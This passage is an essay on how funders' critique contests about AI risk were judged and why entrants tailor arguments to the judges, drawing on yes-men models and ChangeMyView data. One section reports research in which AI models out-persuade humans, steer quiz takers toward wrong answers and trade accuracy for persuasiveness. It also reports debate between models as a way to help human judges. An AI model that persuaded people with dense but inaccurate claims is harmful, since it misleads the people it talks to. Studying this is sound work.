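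The Future Fund planned to make final decisions without explaining them, so if the contest had run its course, a losing entrant could not have known why her essay lost. The fund might never have opened it, might have found a fatal error in it, or might have dismissed a sound argument too quickly. The essay might even have led the fund to lower its credence in catastrophe from 15% to 8%, just short of the threshold for a prize.

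The fund also kept the right to change any rule during the first two weeks, and after that to clarify conditions that were unclear or had "wacky unintended results." This was sensible, because somebody might well have tried to collect $500,000 on a technicality, but it also let the sponsor decide which arguments were technicalities.

Open Philanthropy's rules required disputes to go to individual arbitration instead of court. The judges could be employees or contractors, and the final round could have between one and eight of them, so the rules would have allowed one employee to choose all six winners.

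Publishing reasons would help, though it would not always settle the matter. The Future Fund relied partly on Tom Davidson's reports for Open Philanthropy about when AGI might arrive and how fast it could make the economy grow. Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside experts to review them. In the comments on the Future Fund's announcement, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that all three reviews of the report on AGI's arrival were strongly negative, as were those by two of the three academic economists who reviewed the final version of the growth report. One of these economists, Dietrich Vollrath, put the probability of explosive growth at about zero. Yet Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written that, after going through the arguments and their details, he believed more strongly that this could be the most important century in history.

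Davidson replied that he had published a response to every review. He said the quoted criticisms of the AGI report were mostly about false precision and the use of a single probability measure, and did not show that his estimate was too high. He accepted that the two economists thought explosive growth much less likely than he did, and said he had explained why he still disagreed. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, found none of the quoted criticisms very strong.

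Here the reviews and replies were all public, and careful readers still disagreed about whether the organization had weighed its critics fairly. Nostalgebraist asked for examples of critical reviews that had changed the mind of someone at the Future Fund. Such examples would have been easier to judge, though they would not prove that the fund was right to stand firm on AI. An entrant has better reason to trust a judge who has publicly changed her mind before, to her own disadvantage, than one who only promises to be open-minded.

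### The measles prize

A German lawsuit shows how far a court can check a sponsor's verdict. In November 2011 Stefan Lanka, a biologist who denies that the measles virus exists, offered €100,000 for evidence of it. According to the terms quoted in the report by Podbielski (2014), the expert the court later appointed, Lanka would pay if someone presented "a scientific publication" that proved that the virus exists and determined its diameter.

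Lanka did not expect to pay. DocCheck, a German website for medical professionals, quotes him as writing that "we" know the virus does not exist, and that the prize was meant to get people to educate themselves and put pressure on those responsible. David Bardens, then a medical student, asked whether the offer was serious. When Lanka said yes, Bardens found six papers in his university library and sent Lanka the list and his own bank details. Lanka called the papers worthless and refused to pay.

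Bardens sued in the regional court at Ravensburg. According to The Skeptic's *Stefan Lanka, virus denialism, and proving science in the courtroom*, Podbielski concluded that the six papers together demonstrated the virus's existence and size, and so met the conditions. In 2015 the court ordered Lanka to pay, holding that he had made a binding promise of a reward under section 657 of the German Civil Code and that the papers satisfied the promise's terms.

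The higher regional court in Stuttgart reversed that ruling in February 2016. As DocCheck reports, the judges did not doubt that the virus exists, but Lanka had asked for one publication that proved both its existence and its size, and Bardens had sent six that each established part of this. The court allowed no further appeal. Heilpraxisnet's *Impfgegner* reports that Bardens asked the Federal Court of Justice to let him appeal anyway, without success, so the Stuttgart ruling stood.

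The courts disagreed about what "a scientific publication" required, but neither ruling rested on Lanka's opinion that the papers were worthless. So a sponsor that promises a reward for a result others can examine can't avoid paying just by saying it remains unconvinced, though it can still win on a narrow reading of its own wording.

Section 661 of the same code treats prize competitions differently. A sponsor that sets a deadline for entries can name a judge, or judge the entries itself if it names nobody, and the decision binds the entrants. German law did not govern the three funders' contests, but their terms gave the sponsors much the same power. Even a court willing to review a sponsor's decision despite those terms would have had little to examine. Podbielski could read six papers and compare them with the offer, but no expert could have checked whether Beckstead's credence had fallen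 to 7%.

The case also shows how a sponsor can use an unclaimed prize. Bardens told DocCheck that he had gone to court partly because Lanka and his followers treated the unclaimed money as evidence that they were right. After Bardens lost, Lanka called the Stuttgart ruling a turning point in measles research. Years later, people were still claiming on social media that German judges had found no proof of the virus. Reuters' *German judges in court cases did not rule on whether measles virus exists* (2023) explained that the courts had only settled a dispute over a promised payment. The Future Fund had disclaimed any such authority for its verdicts, but a sponsor can't control how its supporters interpret an unclaimed prize.

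### The dispute over outside judges

If outsiders can't check the sponsor's verdict afterward, they could judge the contest instead. In the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement, David Thorstad asked for a broader panel, citing research on how groups reason. He wrote that social scientists increasingly agree that groups of like-minded people are prone to groupthink and drift toward extremes. He said the risk is greater when members are self-selected and talk largely online. In his view, effective altruists fit most of this description, so a contest judged by their own organizations would mostly confirm what they already believed.

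Thorstad also described what he considered normal practice for a foundation offering a prize on a scientific subject. The foundation would fill at most one or two places on the panel with its own people and give the rest to leading academics and industry professionals, and perhaps a few policymakers. Entrants would have at least six months for original research, and reviewers would not know whose work they were reading.

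A commenter named Larks replied that Thorstad had given good reasons for Open Philanthropy to hire people with a wider range of views and invite entries from a wider range of people, but not to change the judges. Larks argued that the contest was meant to inform Open Philanthropy's work, and nobody else could say which arguments had done that. Nathan Young agreed, writing that prizes from external judges would feel "kind of meaningless." When Thorstad answered that outside judges would be more likely to find the truth, Young replied that the organization wanted specific changes to its plans.

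Thorstad thought this defense assumed the wrong goal. He wrote that using only its own staff as judges, as Open Philanthropy had done, was the right way to find arguments that Open Philanthropy found compelling, but that finding arguments that were in fact compelling required other people. David Mathers went further, suggesting that Open Philanthropy could commit to acting on the judgment of a properly diverse group instead of its own. On this view, it is no defense to say that the contest was meant to update Open Philanthropy's opinion, because that opinion should not be setting the policy.

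Jason Schukraft, replying for Open Philanthropy, called groupthink an underappreciated concern in the movement and acknowledged that the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. He still preferred judges who could represent the organization's point of view. But he added that the contest was only one test of its thinking, and that Open Philanthropy was also working directly with people who disagreed with it about AI risk.

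Larks was right that an outside verdict is useless to a sponsor that ignores it. But a sponsor can treat the verdict as evidence without being bound by it. Suppose Open Philanthropy's staff think a critique has a 20% chance of being sound, and an outside panel praises it. If the panel praises 60% of sound critiques and 20% of unsound ones, its praise has a likelihood ratio of 3. The staff should then raise their estimate to about 43%, which would surely justify another careful reading.

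Thorstad's proposal has weaknesses too. Outside experts have their own prior beliefs and sometimes a financial stake. A panel of industry professionals judging whether AI is dangerous could well include people whose salaries depend on the answer. Mahoney's reviewers were not employees of a funder defending its grants, and they still favored results that agreed with their own views. Adding outsiders helps mainly when their biases differ from the sponsor's, because an argument then has to persuade judges who may resist it for different reasons.

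Few institutions would go as far as Mathers suggested. He himself asked Thorstad whether the same procedure should apply to a university deciding whether to open a department, a local council cutting its budget, or a chief executive setting strategy. Most such bodies take outside advice but make the decision themselves. Decision-makers usually have to answer for the result, and they know things a temporary panel doesn't.

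Outside judges also create a problem for a prize that rewards changed minds. Mathers wrote that he put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI by 2100 at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so even an excellent essay arguing that the risk is low would hardly have changed his mind. If he had judged by that standard, he would have had to favor essays arguing that the risk is higher. A panel that includes the critics' allies therefore has to judge whether an argument is sound and ignore how far it changed anyone's mind.

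Chris Leong, another commenter, thought both kinds of contest were reasonable. He suggested that Open Philanthropy could run its own first and later hold another that aimed for more of a consensus. That seems right as long as nobody confuses the two results. The staff can report which essays changed their beliefs, but they are badly placed to certify that those beliefs are now correct.

### Two mixed designs

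The Future Fund tried to combine its own judgment with an outside check. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, would select a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought an entrant deserved a threshold prize that the fund had not awarded, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000. This guarantee covered at most one entrant on each of the three questions. The panel could also recommend additional smaller prizes. Beckstead and colleagues hoped this would reassure people who were confident in their arguments but doubted the fund's impartiality.

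This was a real concession, since it committed the fund to paying for arguments it had rejected. But it cost the fund less than agreeing with the critic, because an entrant who persuaded the panel but not the fund was guaranteed only 40% of the ordinary threshold prize.

The panel would see only highly upvoted or nominated entries, so it might never see an essay that the fund's own community had ignored. It could also add winners but not remove them. It could therefore help an entrant whose argument the fund had missed or privately accepted, but it could not expose a fund that awarded a prize for an argument that hadn't really changed its mind.

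Commenters disagreed about how much trust the panel deserved. One, posting as rgb, called the panel a credible signal of good faith but warned that outsiders might think the fund had made up the word "superforecaster." Guy Raveh doubted that anyone could be predictably good at reasoning under uncertainty outside their expertise. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that superforecasters had proved themselves only on shorter-term questions, and described them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people." Thorstad suggested putting a superforecaster who was less worried about AI directly on the main panel. FTX collapsed before anyone could learn how often the fund and its jury would have disagreed.

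The writer Sam Harris had tried a different combination of sponsor and outside judge in 2013. His book *The Moral Landscape* argues that science can determine what is morally right, because moral questions are about the well-being of conscious creatures. In the Moral Landscape Challenge, he invited essays of up to 1,000 words refuting the book's central argument. The philosopher Russell Blackford, who had criticized that argument in a review, would pick the best essay, and its author would receive $2,000. If an essay persuaded Harris, the prize would be $20,000.

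More than 400 people entered. Blackford chose an essay by Ryan Born, a philosophy teacher, who argued that science cannot establish the book's most basic premise, that well-being is what we ought to promote. Harris replied at length that every science rests on assumptions it cannot prove, such as the value of evidence and logical consistency, and that morality is no worse off. He had not changed his mind, so Born received the smaller prize. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt had publicly predicted that Harris would not be persuaded.

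Under this design, a good essay could win a prize even if Harris was too stubborn to be persuaded. The public also got a strong objection that someone other than Harris had chosen, along with his reasons for rejecting it. A losing entrant could not expect that much from the Future Fund. Blackford's choice still could not show whether Harris ought to have changed his mind. Born and Harris disagreed partly about how much justification a first principle needs, and which of them a reader thinks won depends largely on the reader's own answer to that question.

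### Persuading a judge is not the same as being right

Even an honest outside judge can be persuaded by a bad argument. Conversational AI has made this problem easier to study, because researchers can have the same system argue for many positions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Skill at winning over an audience is not evidence that the position being argued is true.

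An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also measured accuracy. Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 AI models about political issues. The most persuasive models packed their messages with factual claims, but the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A critique contest may likewise reward essays that are dense with claims but less accurate, since a judge with a hundred essays to read can't check every figure.

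In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with a quiz, so they knew which answers were correct. A human or an AI model tried to steer quiz takers toward right or wrong answers. The AI was better than the humans at both, raising scores when it argued for right answers and lowering them when it argued for wrong ones. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they had good reason not to be fooled.

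The risk grows with the number of entries. Suppose 5 of 100 essays contain a sound argument that the sponsor is wrong, and the judge finds 60% of the sound essays persuasive but only 10% of the unsound ones. About 3 sound essays and 9 or 10 unsound ones will persuade her. So about three-quarters of the essays that persuade her will be unsound, even though she is six times as likely to accept a sound argument as an unsound one. A sponsor should therefore look for the best reply to a winning essay before changing its grants in response.

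Judges can do much better when someone argues the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two AI models that had read the story argued for different answers, and could support their arguments with verified quotations. The human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. In a separate comparison, making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, the reverse of what Hackenburg and colleagues found for a single model arguing alone. In the critique contests, authors mostly argued alone. Anyone could post a rebuttal to a public entry, but the rules did not assign anyone to write one before the judges voted.

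## How entrants adapt their arguments to the judge

An entrant in a critique contest has to persuade particular judges, so she has good reason to learn how they think and write for them. Much of this is just good writing. But the sponsor is worse off if she reshapes her best criticism, or replaces it with a weaker one, because she expects the judges to reject the original.

### The yes-men model

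Economists have studied a similar problem inside firms. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on the supervisor's subjective judgment of their work. This incentive comes from the firm's need to reward effort, so it applies even to workers who aren't timid or inclined to flatter.

The economist Robin Hanson explains the mechanism in his Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men*. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, such as the best setting for a design, and asks an employee to investigate. The harder he works, the more accurate his estimate is likely to be. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can only check his effort by comparing his estimate with hers. Because both estimates are related to the true number, a careful estimate will usually be closer to hers than a careless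 one. But if she pays him for being close to her estimate, he can also earn more by finding out what she thinks.

In this example with invented numbers, a judge and an entrant each have a signal of the truth, meaning an estimate with a random error. The two errors are independent and each has a variance (average squared error) of 1. The entrant also has a clue to the judge's signal, perhaps from something she has published, and the clue differs from her signal by a random error with a variance of 1. Neither knows anything else about the truth. The entrant earns more the closer his report is to the judge's signal.

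His own evidence differs from her signal because of his error and because of hers, so as a guide to her signal it has an error variance of 2. The clue has an error variance of 1. The best guess weights each source by the inverse of its variance, which gives the clue twice the weight of his own evidence:

best guess = 2/3 × clue + 1/3 × own evidence

If his evidence points to 5 and the clue points to 8, he reports 7. If he were trying to estimate the truth, he would reverse the weights and report 6. With a better clue, one with a variance of 0.25, he would give the clue 8/9 of the weight and report about 7.7.

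The better the entrant can guess the judge's signal, the more he seems to agree with her and the less she learns from him. If he reported his own evidence, she could average it with hers and cut her error variance from 1 to 0.5. His shaded report cuts it only to 0.83 with the first clue and 0.94 with the better one. The average squared gap between his number and her signal falls from 2 with an honest report to 0.67 with the first clue and 0.22 with the better one.

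*Yes-Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2007) models employees who compete for a promotion, a setting that resembles a contest. In the model, employees become yes-men when their supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterward. A contest about AGI meets both conditions, since the sponsor has usually held its view for years and must award the prizes long before anyone knows the answer.

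Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied to Prendergast that conformity is avoidable, because a well-designed contract can get a worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. Prendergast had suggested that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay for the sake of honesty. A sponsor that followed Prendergast's advice would pay its critics a flat fee.

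### When the prize rewards disagreement

The model needs some changes before it fits a prize for changing minds, which gives entrants a reason to disagree with the judge's conclusion. An entrant who agreed exactly with Beckstead's 15% credence in catastrophe would not have won a threshold prize. Jay Bailey, commenting on the announcement by Beckstead and colleagues, wrote that the money might tempt him to argue for a probability outside the fund's thresholds, and that he planned to settle on his own probabilities before comparing them with the fund's.

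Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, found a related temptation in a model of paid advice. Paying an adviser to do research gives her a reason to misreport the size of her findings, but not their direction. When the project under study is expensive, she wants to overstate the size, and her client does best to commit in advance to ignoring extreme recommendations. The Future Fund instead tripled its prize for extreme conclusions, although its judges could still reject an argument they thought exaggerated.

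An entrant who disputes the judge's conclusion still has to start from premises the judge accepts. *Attentive Interaction Model* (2018), a study of online persuasion, cites the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton for the principle that persuasive arguments build on premises the hearer already holds. In a contest, then, the pressure to conform shifts from the sponsor's conclusion to its premises, method of argument and vocabulary. Together these make up the sponsor's idiom, the way its own staff write and reason.

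Suppose an essay's argument has five steps, and the judge must accept all of them before she changes her mind. She has a 90% chance of accepting each familiar step and a 50% chance of accepting each unfamiliar one. An essay with one unfamiliar step has about a 33% chance of persuading her, while an essay with three has about a 10% chance. An entrant who thinks that three of the sponsor's premises are wrong may therefore do better to attack only one.

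Beckstead came close to recommending this approach when he invited entrants to dispute the premises of Carlsmith's report. After a commenter named Habryka complained that he didn't know what the fund's cruxes were, Beckstead told him that an entrant could also argue for a different set of propositions. But Beckstead wanted those to come with probabilities too, and with a clear argument from them to a conclusion.

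Even an entrant who doesn't care about the money may distort her advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who wants the same things as the person she advises, except that she gives no weight to the benefit that person would get from rejecting every project. Under some conditions, she recommends the project that looks better even when another would be better for both of them, because the other may not look good enough for that person to accept.

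A contest can produce a similar result. Imagine an entrant who has found two mistakes in a funder's strategy but has time to write only one essay. Correcting the first mistake would save $100 million, but the argument is strange, and she thinks the judges have a 10% chance of accepting it. Correcting the second would save $30 million, and she puts the chance of acceptance at 50%. An essay on the first would therefore save $10 million on average, and an essay on the second $15 million. To help the funder as much as she can, she writes about the smaller mistake, and the funder doesn't hear about the larger one.

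### Stated preferences about style

The Future Fund told entrants what kind of essay it liked. Beckstead and colleagues wanted a deductively valid argument, meaning one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, followed by a careful investigation of each premise. They called this "analytic philosopher style" and gave Carlsmith's report as an example. They also liked explicit probabilities and charitable accounts of opposing views. They thought a group of technical experts who reached quite different conclusions could be persuasive, more so if the experts seemed comfortable with subjective probability.

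The fund presented all of this as suggestions and said that entrants did not have to share its conception of probability. But an entrant hoping for $500,000 would surely take the suggestions seriously, and in the yes-men model they would count as a very accurate clue to the judge's opinion.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, commented that parts of the announcement would predictably put off people outside the fund's own circles. He mentioned phrases such as "you can roughly model me as" and "all of this AI stuff." He also mentioned sources the fund cited, including a post by Holden Karnofsky that used the silly-sounding acronym PASTA for a kind of advanced AI, and a very long report by Ajeya Cotra, spread over several Google Docs. Brundage wasn't sure whether the fund wanted to engage with outsiders, but thought that if it did, it could have chosen its sources more carefully or explained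 them better. Another commenter, Ardenlk, suggested bringing in researchers who found other styles of argument easier to follow than that of analytic philosophy.

The Future Fund's entrants also had to please a wider audience, because the fund relied partly on other people to point out good work. It accepted work published anywhere, but planned to link to every entry from the Effective Altruism Forum. Geoffrey Miller defended using votes and comments on that forum and two related sites to identify essays that had excited people and lacked obvious flaws. He said many of the subject's experts were on those sites. Guy Raveh answered that those experts already shared the fund's views or were even more pessimistic, so relying on them would create a large bias.

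Popularity on the forum may also be a poor guide to what a sponsor wants. A commenter called Finngoeslong claimed that about half the winners of an earlier Open Philanthropy contest, the Cause Exploration Prizes, had received almost no votes or discussion. Open Philanthropy had found them by reading every entry.

Entrants in the AI Worldviews Contest tried to find out what the judges wanted by asking questions in the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement. One asked whether to write a research paper or a forum post. Schukraft replied that the judges would focus on content, and that he hoped style and referencing wouldn't make much difference. Another asked whether bullet points and tables were acceptable, and whether to submit one long essay or several short ones. Schukraft said that bullet points were generally fine, but that he would find it hard to engage with an essay made up mostly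 of tables. He would rather read three essays of 5,000 words than one of 15,000.

This was only a hope, since Schukraft had already conceded to Thorstad that the judges might miss an excellent point. He thought this could happen because they were less familiar with the "stylistic and epistemic conventions" of people with radically different worldviews, though he expected most submissions to come from people who shared the basic worldview of Open Philanthropy's staff. A judge can allow for an odd format or unfamiliar citations much more easily than for different epistemic conventions, which are the rules by which a field decides what counts as a good reason. For example, a historian might support a claim with a detailed comparison of two cases, and a judge used to forecasting might think two cases are too few to support it.

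### Answers in the form of probabilities

The Future Fund's threshold prizes and both of Open Philanthropy's questions were about probabilities, a starting point some critics reject. Raveh reported seeing people online object that it made no sense to put a number on such poorly defined and uncertain events. Another commenter, weeatquince, argued that under best practice in modern risk assessment, probability estimates should play only a limited role.

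Some expert reviewers of Tom Davidson's report on AGI's arrival had similar doubts about its precise estimate. Two of them, Hájek and Strasser, noted that on some views the evidence does not permit any precise probability.

Suppose one of these reviewers had persuaded Beckstead that the evidence was compatible with any credence in catastrophe from 3% to 50%, and that he had no good reason to prefer one figure in that range to another. This would have changed his thinking greatly and might well have affected how he spent the fund's money. But his credence would not have moved to 7% or to 35%, so the reviewer probably could not have claimed a threshold prize. Open Philanthropy's judges could at least have given such an essay credit for clarifying concepts.

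Greg Colbourn was unimpressed by these reviews partly because they criticized Davidson's model without giving different answers. A funder could reasonably make the same complaint, since it has to decide how much to spend. But reviewers who think the question has no precise answer can't give one. A sponsor that expects every critic to supply a number may wrongly assume that a critic who objects to its method doesn't dispute its conclusion.

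### Criticisms outside the questions

The sponsors' choice of questions also left some criticisms without an obvious prize. Dickens noticed that the Future Fund had said it might be basically right about AI but focusing on the wrong aspects of the problem. He thought that no one could win a prize for successfully arguing this, or for showing that another cause deserved more of the money.

In the same discussion, weeatquince listed other arguments that seemed to be out of bounds:

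- The fund should concentrate on conditions that make many risks worse, such as a war between major powers.
- The risk from AI is real, but nobody can do much to reduce it.
- Long-range predictions about technology are too unreliable to guide decisions.
- The fund's philosophy is mistaken, perhaps because it gives the distant future too much weight.

Weeatquince accepted that a broader contest would be harder to run, and did not insist on one. But they worried that the strongest arguments might be out of scope, and that the fund would conclude from disappointing entries that such contests weren't worth repeating.

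An entrant could sometimes have fitted an argument of this kind into the required form, but at the risk of changing its meaning. If nobody can do much to make AI safe, a catastrophe is presumably more likely once AGI arrives, so an essay on intractability might have raised the fund's credence to 35% and won $500,000. Taken alone, the higher credence would seem to justify spending more on AI safety, but the argument behind it is a reason to spend less.

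The questions didn't cover everything the fund worried about. The announcement named two major dangers: that people would lose control of AI, and that whoever controlled it would gain too much power. A commenter named Noah Scales wanted to write about the second, but the catastrophe prize covered only the first.

Phil Goetz objected on more basic grounds that AI safety researchers relied on an outdated philosophy that prized certainty and permanent control. In his view, they should learn from evolution and free markets, which stay stable by constantly changing. He wrote that the fund had already settled on one way of thinking and "just wants help tweaking its Gantt chart" (a project timetable). He did not want to correct probabilities for an approach he thought would do more harm than good, and he wondered what the judges would make of an essay about metaphysics and the theory of knowledge.

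Dickens and Goetz may have overstated how firmly the rules excluded them. The fund also offered $50,000 awards for informing its "overall perspective on these issues," and a generous judge could have given one to an essay on intractability or on the fund's philosophy. But such an award was worth only a tenth of a threshold prize, and Beckstead did not mention the possibility when he answered Dickens.

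### Hiding the judges

The yes-men model supports Open Philanthropy's decision to keep its panel anonymous. According to the Overcoming Bias post, a boss who reveals her estimate before the work begins can no longer encourage effort by rewarding answers close to it, so she should hide her opinion for as long as possible.

But anyone who read the published work that Open Philanthropy recommended, which included material by Cotra, Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Davidson, would know the general view there, though not how far a particular panelist departed from it. Suppose the panelists' opinions were scattered around that view with a variance of 0.25. The published work would then be as good a clue as the better of the two in the earlier example, and a yes-man would still give it 8/9 of the weight without knowing who the judges were.

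Anonymity probably hid the panelists' conclusions better than it hid the kinds of argument they favored. Their conclusions varied too much for an entrant to aim at, but an entrant could still learn from the published reports what sort of argument Open Philanthropy's staff found natural. Anonymity therefore gave the least protection against conformity in premises and method, which a prize for changing minds encourages most.

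Nyman and Cummins suggest evaluating employees by committee, which reduces the importance of any one supervisor's opinion. Open Philanthropy's panel could reduce the importance of opinions on which its members differed, but not of assumptions they all shared.

Secrecy also hinders honest critics, because they need to know what the judges believe. Habryka had started an essay arguing that the risk was high, but couldn't tell whether he was addressing Beckstead's biggest uncertainties. Sempere said he would rather read the reasons behind a person's probabilities than the arguments that person thought would convince others.

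A sponsor can meet some of this need without encouraging imitation by explaining what its forecast depends on, such as how much computing power AGI will require, so that critics know where to look for a mistake. Telling critics that it likes deductive arguments would mainly teach them to put what they already planned to say in deductive form.

### Evidence from ChangeMyView

If judges favor their own way of using language, arguments that sound like them should win more often. ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, offers a partial test. A user posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta (Δ) and explains what changed. As in the contests, the judge decides whether their own mind has been changed.

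Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected more than 20,000 discussions that began between January 2013 and August 2015. To separate how people argued from what they argued, they paired each challenger who won a delta with the unsuccessful challenger in the same discussion whose opening reply used the most similar vocabulary. They considered only discussions with at least ten challengers and opening replies of at least 50 words. This gave them 3,456 pairs to analyze and another 807 for testing their predictions.

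One pair of replies answered a poster who thought people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. The losing commenter asked who would define recklessness and how courts would decide who was to blame for an accident. The winning commenter wrote a longer reply, asking the poster to imagine sharing a road with drivers who had all chosen different speeds.

The researchers then measured how much each reply's wording overlapped with the original post, treating very common words, such as "the" and "of," separately from content words, which carry most of the meaning. A smaller share of the content words in the winning replies came from the original post, and this was the strongest single predictor of success. But the winning replies matched the post more closely in their use of common words. A statistical model that used only these overlap measures picked the winning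 reply in 65.1% of the test pairs, compared with 59.6% for a simpler baseline and 50% for guessing.

Length may explain part of this result, because longer replies won more often and length affects the measures of overlap. When Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, the winners were still less similar to the post in content words, but they were now less similar in common words too. This fits the idea that successful critics say something new, but not that they say it in a voice familiar to the poster. Cutting a reply can remove an important part of it, so imitation may still help, but the study gives little support to the idea that repeating a judge's vocabulary is a good way to persuade her.

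It also can't show that new wording caused the success, and the researchers didn't claim it did. A reply with a new idea will usually need new words. Overlap in words also doesn't measure whether two people share premises or methods, since someone can use entirely new vocabulary while weighing costs and benefits exactly as the poster does. Tan and colleagues left open whether a cost-benefit analysis is the only way to convince a utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on overall well-being. That question is much closer to the one about the sponsor's idiom.

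The study found no rise in success rate over time among challengers who had tried to change at least 16 views. But they faced a different judge in nearly every discussion, so they had less chance to learn one person's tastes than someone who has read a funder's reports for years.

Later studies of the forum don't resolve the question. *Changing Views* (2019) notes that nobody can directly infer which chain of arguments persuaded a person unless that person says so. The forum had grown to more than 3 million users by 2023, but *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) uses discussions that Tan and colleagues had collected from 2013 to 2015, so it can't show whether their finding about wording still held.

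The lesson about new content probably carries over to paid contests. Beckstead said that the published reviews of Carlsmith's report had been helpful but would not have won large prizes, so an entrant who restated them would have had little chance. The apparent openness of ChangeMyView is less likely to carry over, because its users choose which opinions to open to debate and can admit a mistake without canceling a grant or disappointing a colleague. Even so, about 70% of the posters in the discussions Tan and colleagues examined were not persuaded.

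A sponsor could test its own judges more directly. It could commission two versions of the same criticism, one in the sponsor's usual style and one in the style of another field, and randomly assign each judge one version. If the familiar version scored much higher, the sponsor would know that some entrants were losing because of how they wrote.

### The case for the sponsor's idiom

A sponsor has good reasons to prefer arguments in its own terms, such as numerical probabilities. Ben Jones, one of the economists who reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth, declined to pick numbers but thought it "very unlikely" that the economy would reach 30% annual growth. A funder who had put the chance at 10% would know that Jones thought it was lower, but not whether he meant 5% or 0.1%. Dietrich Vollrath's answer of about 0% was much easier to use. Vollrath was also an outside critic, so people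 don't have to share a sponsor's worldview to give it a number.

Stating premises explicitly also helps. Two essays might conclude that the risk from AI is small, one because AGI is far off and the other because engineers will be able to control it. The first might lead the funder to delay its grants, and the second to support the engineers. A deductive argument with a probability on each premise also lets a reader find the premise she rejects and calculate how much it affects the conclusion.

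These are good reasons for the sponsor to have a quantified argument, but the critic doesn't have to write it. A staff member could restate each serious entry in the sponsor's terms and ask the author to check the restatement for distortions. At two hours each, restating all 135 submissions to Open Philanthropy's contest would have taken one person about seven weeks. Restating only the essays that the judges found hardest to follow would have taken much less time.

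## Why few outside skeptics enter

Three days after Open Philanthropy opened its contest, Jason Schukraft expected most entries to come from people who shared his colleagues' basic worldview, and he regretted this.

The Future Fund had been more ambitious. Beckstead and colleagues hoped their large prizes would test a theory that people sometimes put forward, that speculation about the future of AI is "really dumb" and that experts could easily explain its errors but can't be bothered to engage with it.

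The experts in this theory are outside skeptics, who reject the sponsor's conclusion and do not belong to its intellectual community. A prize can test their arguments only if they enter. If an expert reads the rules and decides her time is better spent elsewhere, the sponsor can't tell whether she had a good argument.

Within hours of the announcement, Beckstead asked readers to finish the sentence "I personally would compete in this prize competition, but only if…" Much of the evidence on why people don't enter comes from their answers. But commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly know the fund's arguments already, so their answers are better evidence about hesitant insiders than about experts who never heard of the contest.

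### What an entry is worth

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions for $225,000 in prizes, or about $1,670 per entry. Six entries won, so the average entry had a 4.4% chance of winning, and the average prize was $37,500.

Suppose an insider with an average chance of winning has already read the reports by Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson, and needs 30 hours to write her essay. An outsider has to read the reports before she can say where they go wrong, so suppose she needs 80 hours and has only a quarter of the insider's chance of winning. These figures are assumptions, since neither sponsor published anything that would allow a better estimate.

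| Entrant | Chance of a prize | Expected prize | Hours | Expected pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 4.4% | $1,670 | 30 | $56 |
| Insider's chances, outsider's hours | 4.4% | $1,670 | 80 | $21 |
| Outsider's chances, insider's hours | 1.1% | $417 | 30 | $14 |
| Outsider | 1.1% | $417 | 80 | $5 |

Larger prizes would not close the gap. Open Philanthropy would have needed a prize pool of about $2.4 million to give this outsider an expected $56 an hour. The insider would then expect almost $600 an hour, and many more insiders would presumably enter, which would lower everyone's chances.

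Rewards other than money probably favor insiders too. A losing essay can still earn its author a reputation among people who might later hire her or fund her work, but an economics professor gains little in her own department from a well-received forum post.

The three-month deadline may also have favored people already working on the subject. A commenter named Linch thought the Future Fund should have allowed six months or a year, because most people have jobs and coherent worldviews take a long time to form. Linch wrote that the contest best suited people who already had a counterargument in mind or a draft written. Linch gave this explanation a probability of less than 50% but preferred it to the alternatives. Peter Wildeford suggested that the fund commit in advance to repeating the contest if nobody won the largest prizes.

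Open Philanthropy's contest gave some people much more time than others. People who had started an essay for the Future Fund could submit it, which gave them more than eight months, while those who first heard of the contest in March 2023 had less than twelve weeks.

The Future Fund said it would not reward work that it judged harmful to publish, which created a particular problem for people who thought AGI was far away. Grant Fleming pointed out that a strong case for this view holds that current AI methods lack some critical component. An entrant making that case has to say what is missing, which the fund might judge harmful to publish. Fleming may have overstated the problem, because the fund was mainly worried about concrete plans for building AGI and accepted sensitive entries privately. Still, an entrant could not be sure how the fund would apply the rule.

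### GiveWell's guaranteed payment and narrower question

GiveWell's $500 participation prizes made entering much less of a gamble. With 49 entries and the three main prizes it had advertised, an average entrant's expected winnings were about $1,180. An outsider with a quarter of the average chance of a main prize could still expect about $670, or 57% as much. Without the participation prizes, that outsider's expected winnings would have been only 25% of the average entrant's.

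GiveWell awarded two first prizes of $20,000, eight honorable mentions of $5,000 and 39 participation prizes. The total was $99,500, or about $2,030 per entry, which was more than Open Philanthropy's average even though GiveWell had advertised a pool only about a quarter the size of Open Philanthropy's.

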